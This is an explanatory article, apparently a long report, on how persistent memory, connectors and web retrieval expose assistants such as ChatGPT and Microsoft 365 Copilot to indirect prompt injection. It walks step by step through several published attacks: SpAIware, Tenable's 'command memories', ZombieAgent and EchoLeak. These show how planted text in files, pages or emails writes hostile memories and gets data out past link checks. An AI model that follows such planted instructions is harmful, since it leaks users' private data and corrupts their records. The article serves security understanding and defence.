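# How memory, file access and web retrieval widen the attack surface of AI assistants

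## What assistants store and read, and how an attack moves through it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and ordinary software around it. The software chooses what text the model receives and acts on what it produces. Early assistants worked only from their training and what the user typed. Current ones also keep facts about their users between conversations, search mailboxes and file stores, and read web pages. Each of these abilities adds to the assistant's attack surface, which is the security term for all the points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. Strangers write the web pages, and anybody who knows the user's address can send mail to a mailbox that also holds private correspondence. Stored memory holds private facts, and it can also keep a stranger's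 words long after the user has closed the page they came from.

### One stream of text

A language model receives instructions, memories, files and web pages through the same input. Before each reply, the assistant's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will use to produce that reply, whoever wrote it. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), stored memories, the conversation so far, any files or web pages the assistant has fetched, and the user's latest request. The software splits this text into tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates, and the model produces its reply one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Some assistants work as agents, which carry out a task by calling tools in several steps. The result of every tool call is added to the same context, and the model continues from there.

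Developers usually use markers to divide the stream of text into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists these roles as system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and tool output. Each role carries a degree of authority. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output, which includes web pages, as information and never as instructions.

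Ye and colleagues tested how well the labels work. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in markers that assigned it to the user. The labels made almost no difference in this test, which used one conversation and one fairly small open model. Across several models, the researchers also found that text that sounded like a user's registered as user text even when it was labelled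 as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The finding affects how to interpret good test scores. A model can refuse a hostile command on a web page because it identifies the page as outside material, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Only the first kind of refusal should carry over to new attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on resemblance to known attacks. They point to models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail almost every time against human testers and adaptive attacks, which are revised with knowledge of the defence.

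Better training may narrow the gap, but only so far. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same representational space without enforced separation. It compares these models with conventional computers, which keep programs and data in one memory. Attackers learned to get data executed as code, and holding them off took a combination of changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages. The proof still allows for a great deal of improvement, and it does not cover designs that enforce separation from outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists some candidates for such designs, including blocks of context that the system treats as non-executable and an external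 policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the difficulty is making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

Even a clean separation between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can steer an agent that obeys no outside instructions, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. A wrong account number in a document could do this without containing any instruction. This matters a good deal for memory, because most of what an assistant remembers is stated as fact.

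### Indirect prompt injection

Until early 2023, most work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in content the assistant reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. The planted text that carries an attacker's instructions or false facts is called the payload. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text on the page affected the model even when it was invisible to a human reader. An attacker could leave a payload on a public page for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They mentioned, in a parenthesis,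 that an attacker could make an intrusion last by having the injection copied into memory, and they noted that plugins could already save ChatGPT conversations together with the documents retrieved in them.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection", the older part of the term "indirect prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he modelled the term on SQL injection, an attack on databases that works because careless software combines a visitor's text and the database command in one string. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to say something its developer forbids. A jailbreak mostly harms the developer's reputation, while an indirect injection harms a user who has done nothing unusual.

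In another post from the same month, Willison (2025) wrote that models cannot consider where tokens came from once they process them. The later experiments show that this is slightly too strong. A classifier could detect a trace of the role markers, although an imitation of style overwhelms it.

### How a memory gets written and brought back

Persistent memory is information an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger context window improves recall within a session but does not automatically carry information over to the next. That requires a memory system, the software that decides what to store, in what form, and what to bring back.

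*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which assistants write to memory. In one, used by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation, so the model that has just read a stranger's document also chooses what to save. In the other, a separate manager such as Mem0 extracts facts from the conversation afterwards. The manager can save a false fact from the transcript even if the assistant's model ignored the payload and replied sensibly. Because the manager runs on its own schedule, a defence that checks replies as they appear cannot control what it writes.

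An explicit request to remember something is one possible trigger for a memory write. Lin and colleagues also list automatic summaries of a dialogue, observations an agent makes while working, and memories that another agent shares. Many systems later compress, merge or discard entries, which can change what a record means. In one experiment they review, a user made a claim in one session, and the agent's notes in the next session sometimes stated it more confidently than the user had. Similarly, a hostile entry that the system distils into a general lesson may rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative than the original did.

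The simplest way to bring memories back is to put all of them into every context. This suits short lists, but it also puts any planted entry into every later conversation, relevant or not. Where the memories are placed also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to put user memories in the system prompt, where they carried high authority. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* records that Anthropic removed them from the prompt in version 2.1.50 after Cisco researchers reported the problem.

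With larger stores, the system has to select which memories to read, usually by similarity search. An embedding model turns each memory into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same with the new request and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. It then puts a fixed number of the best matches, such as five or ten, into the context. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how a poisoned entry lies dormant until the user makes a similar enough request, which can be as ordinary as asking to send an email or schedule a meeting. The attacker never sees the store or the later request, but can guess what people usually ask and phrase the false memory to match.

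A memory system can also have another language model pick the relevant entries by reading them or short descriptions of them. This can catch connections that a similarity score misses. It also exposes the planted text to one more model that is equally vulnerable to instructions in the text it reads.

Pulipaka and colleagues put writing and retrieval into a compact notation. Let M be the memories stored so far and U the user's input, which has two parts, U = (q, d): the question q, and any document or page d that comes with it. A writing function W decides what to add:

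M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

In words, the new memory M' is the old memory together with whatever the writer extracts from the current input, given what is already there. In a later conversation the user sends a new input U'. A retrieval function R picks memories, and the model G generates the reply y:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

The reply depends on the new input and on the memories retrieved for it. The weakness is that W takes all of U, including d, which a stranger may have written. Because the later reply depends on M', it can depend on d even though d does not appear in U'. The union sign is a simplification, since real systems also merge and delete entries, but it shows that an entry can outlast its source, which is the property an attacker needs.

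### A preference about invoices, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small workshop tells an assistant to sort invoices by customer name. The assistant saves the preference and sorts next month's invoices that way. Now suppose the owner never said this, but asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's terms of business, which contain a passage written so that an assistant will mistake it for the user's preference. The assistant saves it, and the invoices are sorted by customer name as before. This outcome is harmless, but a harmful instruction could be saved in the same way.

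The attack enters when the supplier's document joins the context. The attacker needs only a document that the owner will open, with no account and no knowledge of the workshop's memories. Other attacks assume more access. Lin and colleagues compare three attacks. AgentPoison requires the ability to write into the agent's store, and exceeded 80% success with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA gets hostile records into memory by sending the agent ordinary queries. eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent happens to visit.

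Next, the owner wants to know whether the new terms fit with past billing, so the assistant opens a folder of old invoices through a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service such as mail or file storage. The assistant's context now contains both the supplier's text and the workshop's accounts. An attack that completes within a single conversation would target the accounts at this point. Attacks through memory can skip this step, because the data the attacker wants may turn up later.

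At the storage stage, the memory tool or the manager saves a note that the user wants invoices sorted by customer name. This is a small example of memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later conversations. Unless the system also records where each piece of information came from, known as its provenance, the note looks exactly like one the owner dictated.

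Three weeks later the owner starts a new conversation and asks for the March invoices. The document is no longer in the context. Because the request and the stored line both concern invoices, a similarity search is likely to rank the line near the top, and retrieval adds it to the model's context as something known about the user. The assistant then sorts the invoices by customer name, but no data has left the workshop.

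The last stage of the attack depends on the content of the stored preference. If the preference were that the user always wants copies of invoices uploaded to a certain outside address, the assistant would upload them there to be helpful, even though the user never had that habit. Moving private data to a place an attacker can read is called exfiltration.

Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the writer stores the adversarial memory, a later request retrieves it, and the reply then serves the attacker's goal. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chance of storage, the chance of retrieval given storage, and the chance of use given retrieval. If each were 80%, the attack would succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A high figure for one stage, such as the storage rate of up to 99.8% that they measured on GPT-5.5, doesn't show how often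 the attack does harm. However, the entry stays in the store, so each new conversation gives the attacker another chance at retrieval.

### The lethal trifecta, and what memory adds to it

In June 2025, Willison described the combination that exposes an assistant to this kind of theft, which he named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An assistant with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the private data they specify and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the assistant then has no private data to take, no stranger's instructions to follow, or no way to send the data out.

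The rule is useful because applying it doesn't require judging how easily a given model can be tricked. It is also easy to break by accident. Willison gives the example of a tool that connected assistants to GitHub, the site where programmers keep their code, and supplied all three ingredients. It could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, as well as the user's private repositories, and it could publish what the assistant had read by opening pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Ways to send data out are particularly hard to count, since any ability to load an image from a web address can pass data along inside the address.

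Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since April 2023, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. This stops the particular leak, but the model is still just as likely to follow planted text. It also protects only the combination of tools the vendor controls, so a user who connects more tools can create another such route. Willison is skeptical of products that claim to filter out 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

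Persistent memory lets an attacker plant an instruction in one conversation and cause harm in a later one, so the three ingredients no longer have to meet in a single conversation. The owner of the workshop can read the supplier's terms in a conversation that uses no private files and has no way to send data out, then work with the accounts and the mailbox in another that contains no outside document. Each conversation passes Willison's test on its own, but the line stored during the first is carried into the second. Applying the rule to an assistant with memory therefore means counting as exposure everything that could have written to the store, possibly months earlier.

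The delay also makes detection harder. Lin and colleagues observe that planting is over before the harmful action begins, so a monitor that examines one exchange at a time cannot examine both steps together. By the time of the harmful action, the original page may have changed or disappeared. Deleting the bad entry may not be enough if the system has since built on it. In one study they cite, agents distilled new skills from earlier ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants too restored more, but not all of it.

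The trifecta was not meant to cover harms that occur without data leaving the account. For example, a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand can bias shopping advice for months, and blocking outbound data does not prevent this.

### Where OWASP places it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, includes Memory & Context Poisoning as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The list drew on more than 100 contributors and covers AI systems that plan and act across several steps. In *Agentic Security*, a presentation on the list, project co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) describes attackers planting forged or misleading content in an agent's short-term context or long-term stores, so that the agent trusts it as true in later tasks. His example is an attack on Gemini in which crafted text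 enters long-term memory and the assistant gives wrong answers weeks later. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers the more immediate case, in which a document or email makes the agent pursue someone else's objective.

Read literally, ASI06 would also cover nearly all of ASI01, because any indirect prompt injection puts hostile text into an agent's context. A co-lead of the ASI06 entry, writing on OWASP's blog in May 2026, distinguishes it by persistence, meaning that the corrupted content stays available and continues to shape what the agent does. This reading is more useful because it identifies the attacks that continue after the conversation ends.

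A flaw's place on such a list reflects how dangerous the compilers think it is, which may not match how often attackers exploit it. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP's older list, which covers language-model applications in general, still had prompt injection in first place in August 2026. Real cases also span more than one entry. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an assistant relied on a poisoned memory to vouch for it, and he files the case under ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

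## ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026: three attacks and the fixes between them

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans that September, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported. Over the next two years, outside researchers demonstrated three attacks that used this memory to persist in an account after the original conversation ended. OpenAI's fixes mostly blocked one route for sending data out or barred one combination of features, and the next attack used a route the fix had not covered.

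### The link check of December 2023

The first of the three attacks relied on a leak older than the memory feature. ChatGPT's replies can include images, which the user's app requests from whatever server hosts them. Planted text can make ChatGPT write an image address that contains private details from the conversation. When the app requests the image, the server's owner can read those details in the server's log. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in April 2023. He recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that OpenAI then had no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and showed little interest in fixing the problem. He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which in May 2023 stopped Bing Chat from loading such images.

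OpenAI's first fix, in December 2023, was more permissive. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that when a reply contained an image, the app on the user's device sent the image's address to a checking service called url_safe and did not load the image if the service classified the address as unsafe. The check ran on OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's programmers had to add the request for it to each app separately. At first only the web version of ChatGPT made the request. The iPhone app still loaded every image, so an attack that failed in a browser still worked on a phone.

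Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had put the check on the device for speed, so that replies could appear on screen as the model produced them. He argued for checking on the server, where one change would have covered every app. Willison, in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the measure "half-baked", partly because the iPhone app lacked the check and partly because he expected attackers to find addresses that passed it. Both problems turned up again. The macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024 lacked the check, and Rehberger found the same gap in the Android app.

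### A web page that writes to memory

In May 2024, Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could trigger bio, the internal tool behind ChatGPT's new memory feature. ChatGPT calls bio to save a memory, and OpenAI's software then adds the saved entries to the system prompt of later conversations. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, he tried three ways to get such text into a chat: a Google Docs file opened through a connected account, an uploaded image, and a web page. The document and the image both worked. Every bullet point in his test document became a separate memory, which a new conversation then used. He could store dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

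The web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but did not call the memory tool. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI had built a firm control, such as switching tools off once outside text had entered the chat. Further testing ruled that out. The model resisted some wordings but followed others, though unreliably to begin with. By the time of his follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, his test pages could add or erase memories nearly every time. He attributed this to the system prompt, the stored memories, the user's words and the website's text sharing one trust boundary, meaning that the software gave them all equal power to trigger a tool.

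OpenAI closed the May report as a model safety issue. In June Rehberger sent a second report, which combined the memory flaw with the old image leak. He named the combination SpAIware, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack. A user of the macOS app asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page or document. Text in it makes ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to include an image in future replies and put the user's messages in the image's address. The app doesn't perform the link check, so it requests the image and sends the messages to the image's server. The image can be invisible, so the user sees a normal answer.

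ChatGPT loaded its saved memories into every new chat, so it kept following the instruction and sending out the user's messages and its own replies until someone deleted the entry. That same June, *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) independently pointed out that memory lets an attacker tell ChatGPT to watch for a particular kind of personal detail, so the attacker can steal details the user reveals only after the attack begins.

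OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the fix added the link check to the macOS and iOS apps, which had lacked it. This blocked the route SpAIware had used to send data out, but Rehberger stated that a website or document could still store any memories, and he advised users to review their saved memories regularly. A planted instruction to send data out would work again as soon as someone found another route.

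Rehberger found several ways around the link check within weeks. The check trusted certain domains, and on at least one of them anybody could rent storage space and read a log of the requests sent to it. He reported this to OpenAI in early October 2024, along with a more elaborate attack on memory. In that attack, the planted entry had ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a public page whenever the user started a new conversation. The attacker could therefore change the instructions from day to day, as the operator of a network of hijacked computers does, whereas SpAIware's instruction was fixed when it was planted. Rehberger used the new attack to rewrite the stored name and age of his test user.

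Some of the October bypasses still worked well into 2025, when Embrace The Red published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then OpenAI had given ChatGPT a second kind of recall, which placed material from recent conversations in the context alongside the saved memories. The leak itself was unchanged, but the new feature let it expose what a user had typed before the attack as well as after it.

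### A safety issue or a security flaw

OpenAI did not publish its reasons for closing the May 2024 report as a model safety issue, and Rehberger wrote that he would like to know them. The way the attack works offers a reasonable case for that classification. The fault was in how the model handled a piece of text. The memory tool correctly carried out the model's command, and nobody guessed a password or accessed a server without permission. Faults in how a model handles text vary from one attempt to the next, and developers reduce them with further training because there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

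In March 2026, OpenAI drew a similar line when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, separate from its existing security bounty, for reports of real risks that may fall short of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The first item on its list is prompt injection by third parties and the data theft that results. A report qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold suits the variable behaviour of a model, but it would be odd for an ordinary software flaw, which tends to work whenever the conditions are right.

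Rehberger bases his case on the effect on the user, since a stranger can add records to another person's account and delete existing ones. Protecting stored data from unauthorised changes, known as integrity, is a basic aim of computer security, whether the intruder used a broken login or a misdirected model. The remedies he proposed were also ordinary software controls, which don't need a model that recognises an attack. ChatGPT could ask the user before deleting memories, stop calling tools automatically once a chat contains outside text, and limit how many memories it saves at once.

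Rehberger has the better argument about memory. How often a model follows planted text may well be a matter for training, but OpenAI chose to let the model write to a permanent store without the user's approval, with a small "Memory updated" notice as the only sign. The label may also have affected what OpenAI fixed. It closed the report about writing to memory, and when a later report combined the same weakness with data theft, it fixed the theft. The distinction probably matters less now, because both of OpenAI's bounty teams triage the safety reports and can pass them to each other.

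### A separate browsing model, and what it passed on

At the end of 2024, researchers at the security company Tenable found that OpenAI had a further protection that kept web pages away from the user's data. They published the full results in November 2025 as *HackedGPT*. They concluded that when ChatGPT opened a web address, it passed the page to a second, less capable model called SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or the conversation. In one test, they saved a memory asking for emojis in every answer. ChatGPT's own answers included emojis, but SearchGPT's did not.

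Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* says OpenAI presumably meant this to limit the damage from hostile pages. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. SearchGPT, the model that read the pages, followed planted instructions very readily in Tenable's tests, but it lacked access to private data, the first ingredient in Willison's lethal trifecta.

But SearchGPT still had to return its findings to ChatGPT. Tenable's researchers planted text that made SearchGPT end a harmless summary with new instructions for ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the whole conversation again and followed the instructions. With a variant of this method, the researchers got ChatGPT to save memories that made it try to send out private information with every later response. They called these "command memories".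 The isolation had kept private data from reaching the browsing model, but text could still pass from the browsing model to the model that held the memories.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models gave too little weight to the labels that mark where text comes from. Better attention to labels would not have helped much here, because once the summary was in the conversation, it was wrongly labeled as something ChatGPT had said.

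The researchers needed two other flaws to turn this into theft. One was a fault in how the ChatGPT website displayed certain blocks of text, which hid the planted instructions from the user but left them in the context. The other was in the link check, url_safe, which approved links to a trusted domain even though that domain forwarded the request to another site. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) credits Rehberger with similar work, published while Tenable was waiting for OpenAI to respond.

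Attackers could plant the text in many places. In one demonstration it was a reader's comment under a blog post, and the victim only asked ChatGPT to summarize the post. An attacker who uses a comment section doesn't have to own a website or persuade anybody to visit one. In another, the researchers built sites on niche subjects, chosen to avoid competing search results, and waited for search engines to index them. The sites showed the planted text only when SearchGPT visited. A user who asked ChatGPT about the subject triggered the attack without opening anything. Such an attack is called zero-click because it needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. The test shows that search can deliver an attack, but it did not examine how easily an attacker could get such a page into the answers to popular questions.

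Tenable's researchers did most of their work on GPT-4o and repeated several demonstrations on GPT-5 after its release. The demonstration that wrote to memory ran on GPT-4o. They sent OpenAI the full report on memory on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times up to the middle of March 2025, but Tenable's advisory still lists no solution. OpenAI responded much faster to a related finding, in which clicking a prepared link opened ChatGPT and submitted a prompt written by the attacker. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that OpenAI received the report on 15 April 2025 and that every user had the fix, which included a better link check, by 30 April. By November, according to Tenable, OpenAI had fixed some of the seven flaws and techniques in *HackedGPT*.

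The link check became stricter in the meantime. During 2025, Rehberger noticed that it no longer ran visibly on the user's device, a change he had asked for in 2023. He dates a stronger version to about August, and that version stopped the bypasses he had been demonstrating.

### ZombieAgent: a file, a memory and a mailbox

By then OpenAI had also added connectors, which let ChatGPT read users' accounts on Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and similar services. Each of these services holds private data and receives text from strangers. On 26 September 2025 Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported a group of attacks that exploited both facts. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attacks and three restrictions that OpenAI already had in place.

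One restriction addressed the familiar leak by letting ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added. The other two were meant to stop an attacker from using memory to influence later chats. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory there, which would keep a hostile email from becoming a stored instruction. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory, so a planted entry could not leak data as SpAIware's had.

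The rule on connectors and memory stopped ChatGPT from using memory after it had opened the mailbox in the same chat, but still let it open the mailbox after using memory. The permitted order was the usual one, because ChatGPT has the stored memories from the start of a conversation.

Radware's attack used an uploaded file to write to memory, because it needed a method that did not involve a connector. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, for instance in white text on a white background or in a footer that nobody reads. ChatGPT could create, change and delete memories on instructions from a shared file, so when the victim shared the document, it saved two standing rules. Under the first, whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT had to look in the mailbox for a certain email from the attacker and carry out the instructions in it. Under the second, it had to save any sensitive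 information that the user mentioned. The victim had to share the file only once.

From then on, every new chat begins with the planted rules in the context. When the user asks an ordinary question, ChatGPT reads the first rule, opens the mailbox through the connector, finds the attacker's email and follows its instructions before answering. The restriction on web addresses from memory doesn't stop this, because the addresses are in the email rather than the planted memory. The attacker can presumably change the instructions by sending a new email, just as Rehberger's attack picked up new ones from a public page.

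No chat in this sequence broke the rule on connectors and memory. The first used a file and then memory, and the later ones used memory and then a connector. OpenAI's software tracked the features used within a single chat, but the attack was spread over two. Radware's account leaves one step unclear, however. If the first planted rule opens the mailbox at every message, the ban on using memory afterwards should interfere with the second rule, which saves new information to memory.

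To get the data out, Radware used addresses prepared in advance, which ChatGPT could open without altering them. The ban on altering addresses was meant to keep private data from being written into them, but an assistant can also reveal information to the owner of a set of pages through its choice of which ones to visit. The requests went out from OpenAI's servers without passing through the victim's computer. Radware (2026) points out in its announcement that a company's firewall and the monitoring software on its staff's machines would therefore have recorded nothing.

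Attackers could use their access to memory for more than stealing data. Radware's researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. Once the file had written to memory, none of OpenAI's three restrictions would have prevented this, because the attack involves no connector and sends no data out.

One variant of the attack could spread through the victim's contacts. An email instructs ChatGPT to collect addresses from recent messages in the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sends the same email to each address. Recipients are at risk only if they too have connected their mailbox to ChatGPT and ask it to do something with their mail. The attack would therefore spread faster where this is common, as it could be inside a company that has given the tool to all its staff. Radware says a "worm-like" campaign could happen, a reference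 to programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. It demonstrated the technique but did not measure an outbreak.

Only part of ZombieAgent fits Radware's description of it as a zero-click attack. The attacker can steal from a mailbox and spread the attack through the victim's contacts once the victim makes an ordinary request about email. To gain a lasting hold on memory, as Radware demonstrated it, the attacker needs the victim to share a prepared file. This is a modest requirement, since people often give assistants documents from others, but the attacker still has to get the file to the victim and wait for them to share it.

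Bugcrowd, the company that handles reports for OpenAI's bug bounty, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date. Radware does not describe what the fix changed. Connectors also moved from trial to general release in December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

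A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained the company's current approach to links. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public web addresses, and ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it looks for a different source or warns the user first. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The rule also deals with the forwarding trick that Tenable used, since it no longer relies on a domain's reputation. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, but he notes that planted text can still influence ChatGPT. He adds, as OpenAI acknowledges, that small amounts of data can still leak through the choice of which indexed addresses to open. OpenAI has since added an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that further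 restricts how data can leave.

### What a rule about two features leaves open

The rule that separated memory from connectors was a sensible response to an obvious danger, and it probably stopped the simplest attack, an email that adds its own text to memory. But it covered only two features, used in one order. An attack might pass through at least four: web pages, uploaded files, connectors and memory. These four form 12 ordered pairs (4 × 3), of which the rule covered one, and 24 ordered chains of three different features (4 × 3 × 2). Radware's attack ran from file to memory to connector. Every feature that a company adds creates more possible chains, and memory lets a chain run across separate chats.

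Tenable's attack exposed a related problem. OpenAI had separated two models by what each could read, but the text crossed between them in a summary, which looked like the feature's normal output. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a better way to describe such flaws. It divides a system into zones of differing trust and traces the paths data can take between them, including unplanned ones. In these terms, the file, the web comment and the email are all cases of a stranger's text entering the assistant's context, and memory is another place where that text can persist.

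Rehberger had recommended something close to this in 2024. He wanted ChatGPT to mark outside text as untrusted and track that mark through the system, so that a chat containing such text could not trigger powerful tools unprompted. If the memory created from Radware's file had kept the mark, ChatGPT could have refused to follow its instruction to open a mailbox, regardless of the order of the features. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes a similar approach. It distinguishes sources, through which an attacker can influence the system, from sinks, which are actions that become dangerous in the wrong circumstances. OpenAI assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit what it can achieve. The main safeguard described is again a check on outgoing information, which either asks the user to confirm a transmission of information from the conversation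 or blocks it. A planted memory that only makes ChatGPT give bad advice would not trigger this check.

Blunt rules also inconvenience users. In *ChatGPT can't create new memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people with memory switched on reported that ChatGPT saved nothing and told them to enable the feature. The cause was a developer setting for connectors, which turned memory off while it was active. One user's solution was to switch the setting off. People who want both features have a reason to look for a way around such a rule, and a company has a reason to relax it.

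ChatGPT no longer keeps connected apps generally separate from memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, lists apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app unless that app or source restricts it. Some narrower limits remain. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* mentions that some app calls, sensitive sources and connected content can block new memories, but OpenAI doesn't list which ones, so a user cannot easily tell whether an email from a stranger could lead to a new memory. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to a personalised answer. This gives a suspicious user somewhere to start looking, although OpenAI warns that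 the list may be incomplete.

Researchers demonstrated all three attacks on accounts and pages they controlled, and none of their reports identifies a victim. The demonstrations show that the routes existed in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but not how often anyone else used them. A Radware vice president says in the company's announcement that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot that ZombieAgent revealed, but the announcement's legal notice lists that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement.

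## Microsoft 365 Copilot: how one email could reach a company's files

The attacks on ChatGPT used a stored memory to carry a stranger's instructions into later conversations. A mailbox can do the same when an assistant searches it, because anyone who knows the address can send a message that stays there until a search retrieves it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. They named the attack EchoLeak. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

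Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack. Only a company's own staff can query its Copilot, so an outsider can't ask it for a file directly.

### How a stranger's email ends up beside internal documents

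When an employee asks a question, Copilot's software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) reports that the search covered the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Because the search selected material by its relevance to the question, it could retrieve a stranger's email along with an internal report, and the model could receive both in one stream of text.

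In the notation introduced earlier, the mailbox takes the place of the memory M'. The attacker adds to it by sending an email, and no writing function W selects which messages to keep. This makes the attack simpler than memory poisoning, which fails if the assistant never saves the payload.

Aim's researchers called the result an "LLM scope violation". By Ravia's definition, this occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email that makes the model draw on a salary file in the same context would qualify, but an email that misstates the date of a meeting would not, even if Copilot repeated the error.

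Ravia wanted a narrower term than prompt injection because narrow terms help engineers design protections. He compared the problem to buffer overflows, a large family of errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a name for overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could build a safeguard for that region. A defence against scope violations would look for outside text that leads the assistant to use other data, whether or not the text resembles an attack. But ordinary business email does this too. A customer who asks about a delayed order wants an answer from the company's records, and an employee may well ask Copilot to draft one. The attack and the ordinary request differ only in whether the employee consented, which the software would have to infer from what the employee typed.

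### From the inbox to the attacker's server

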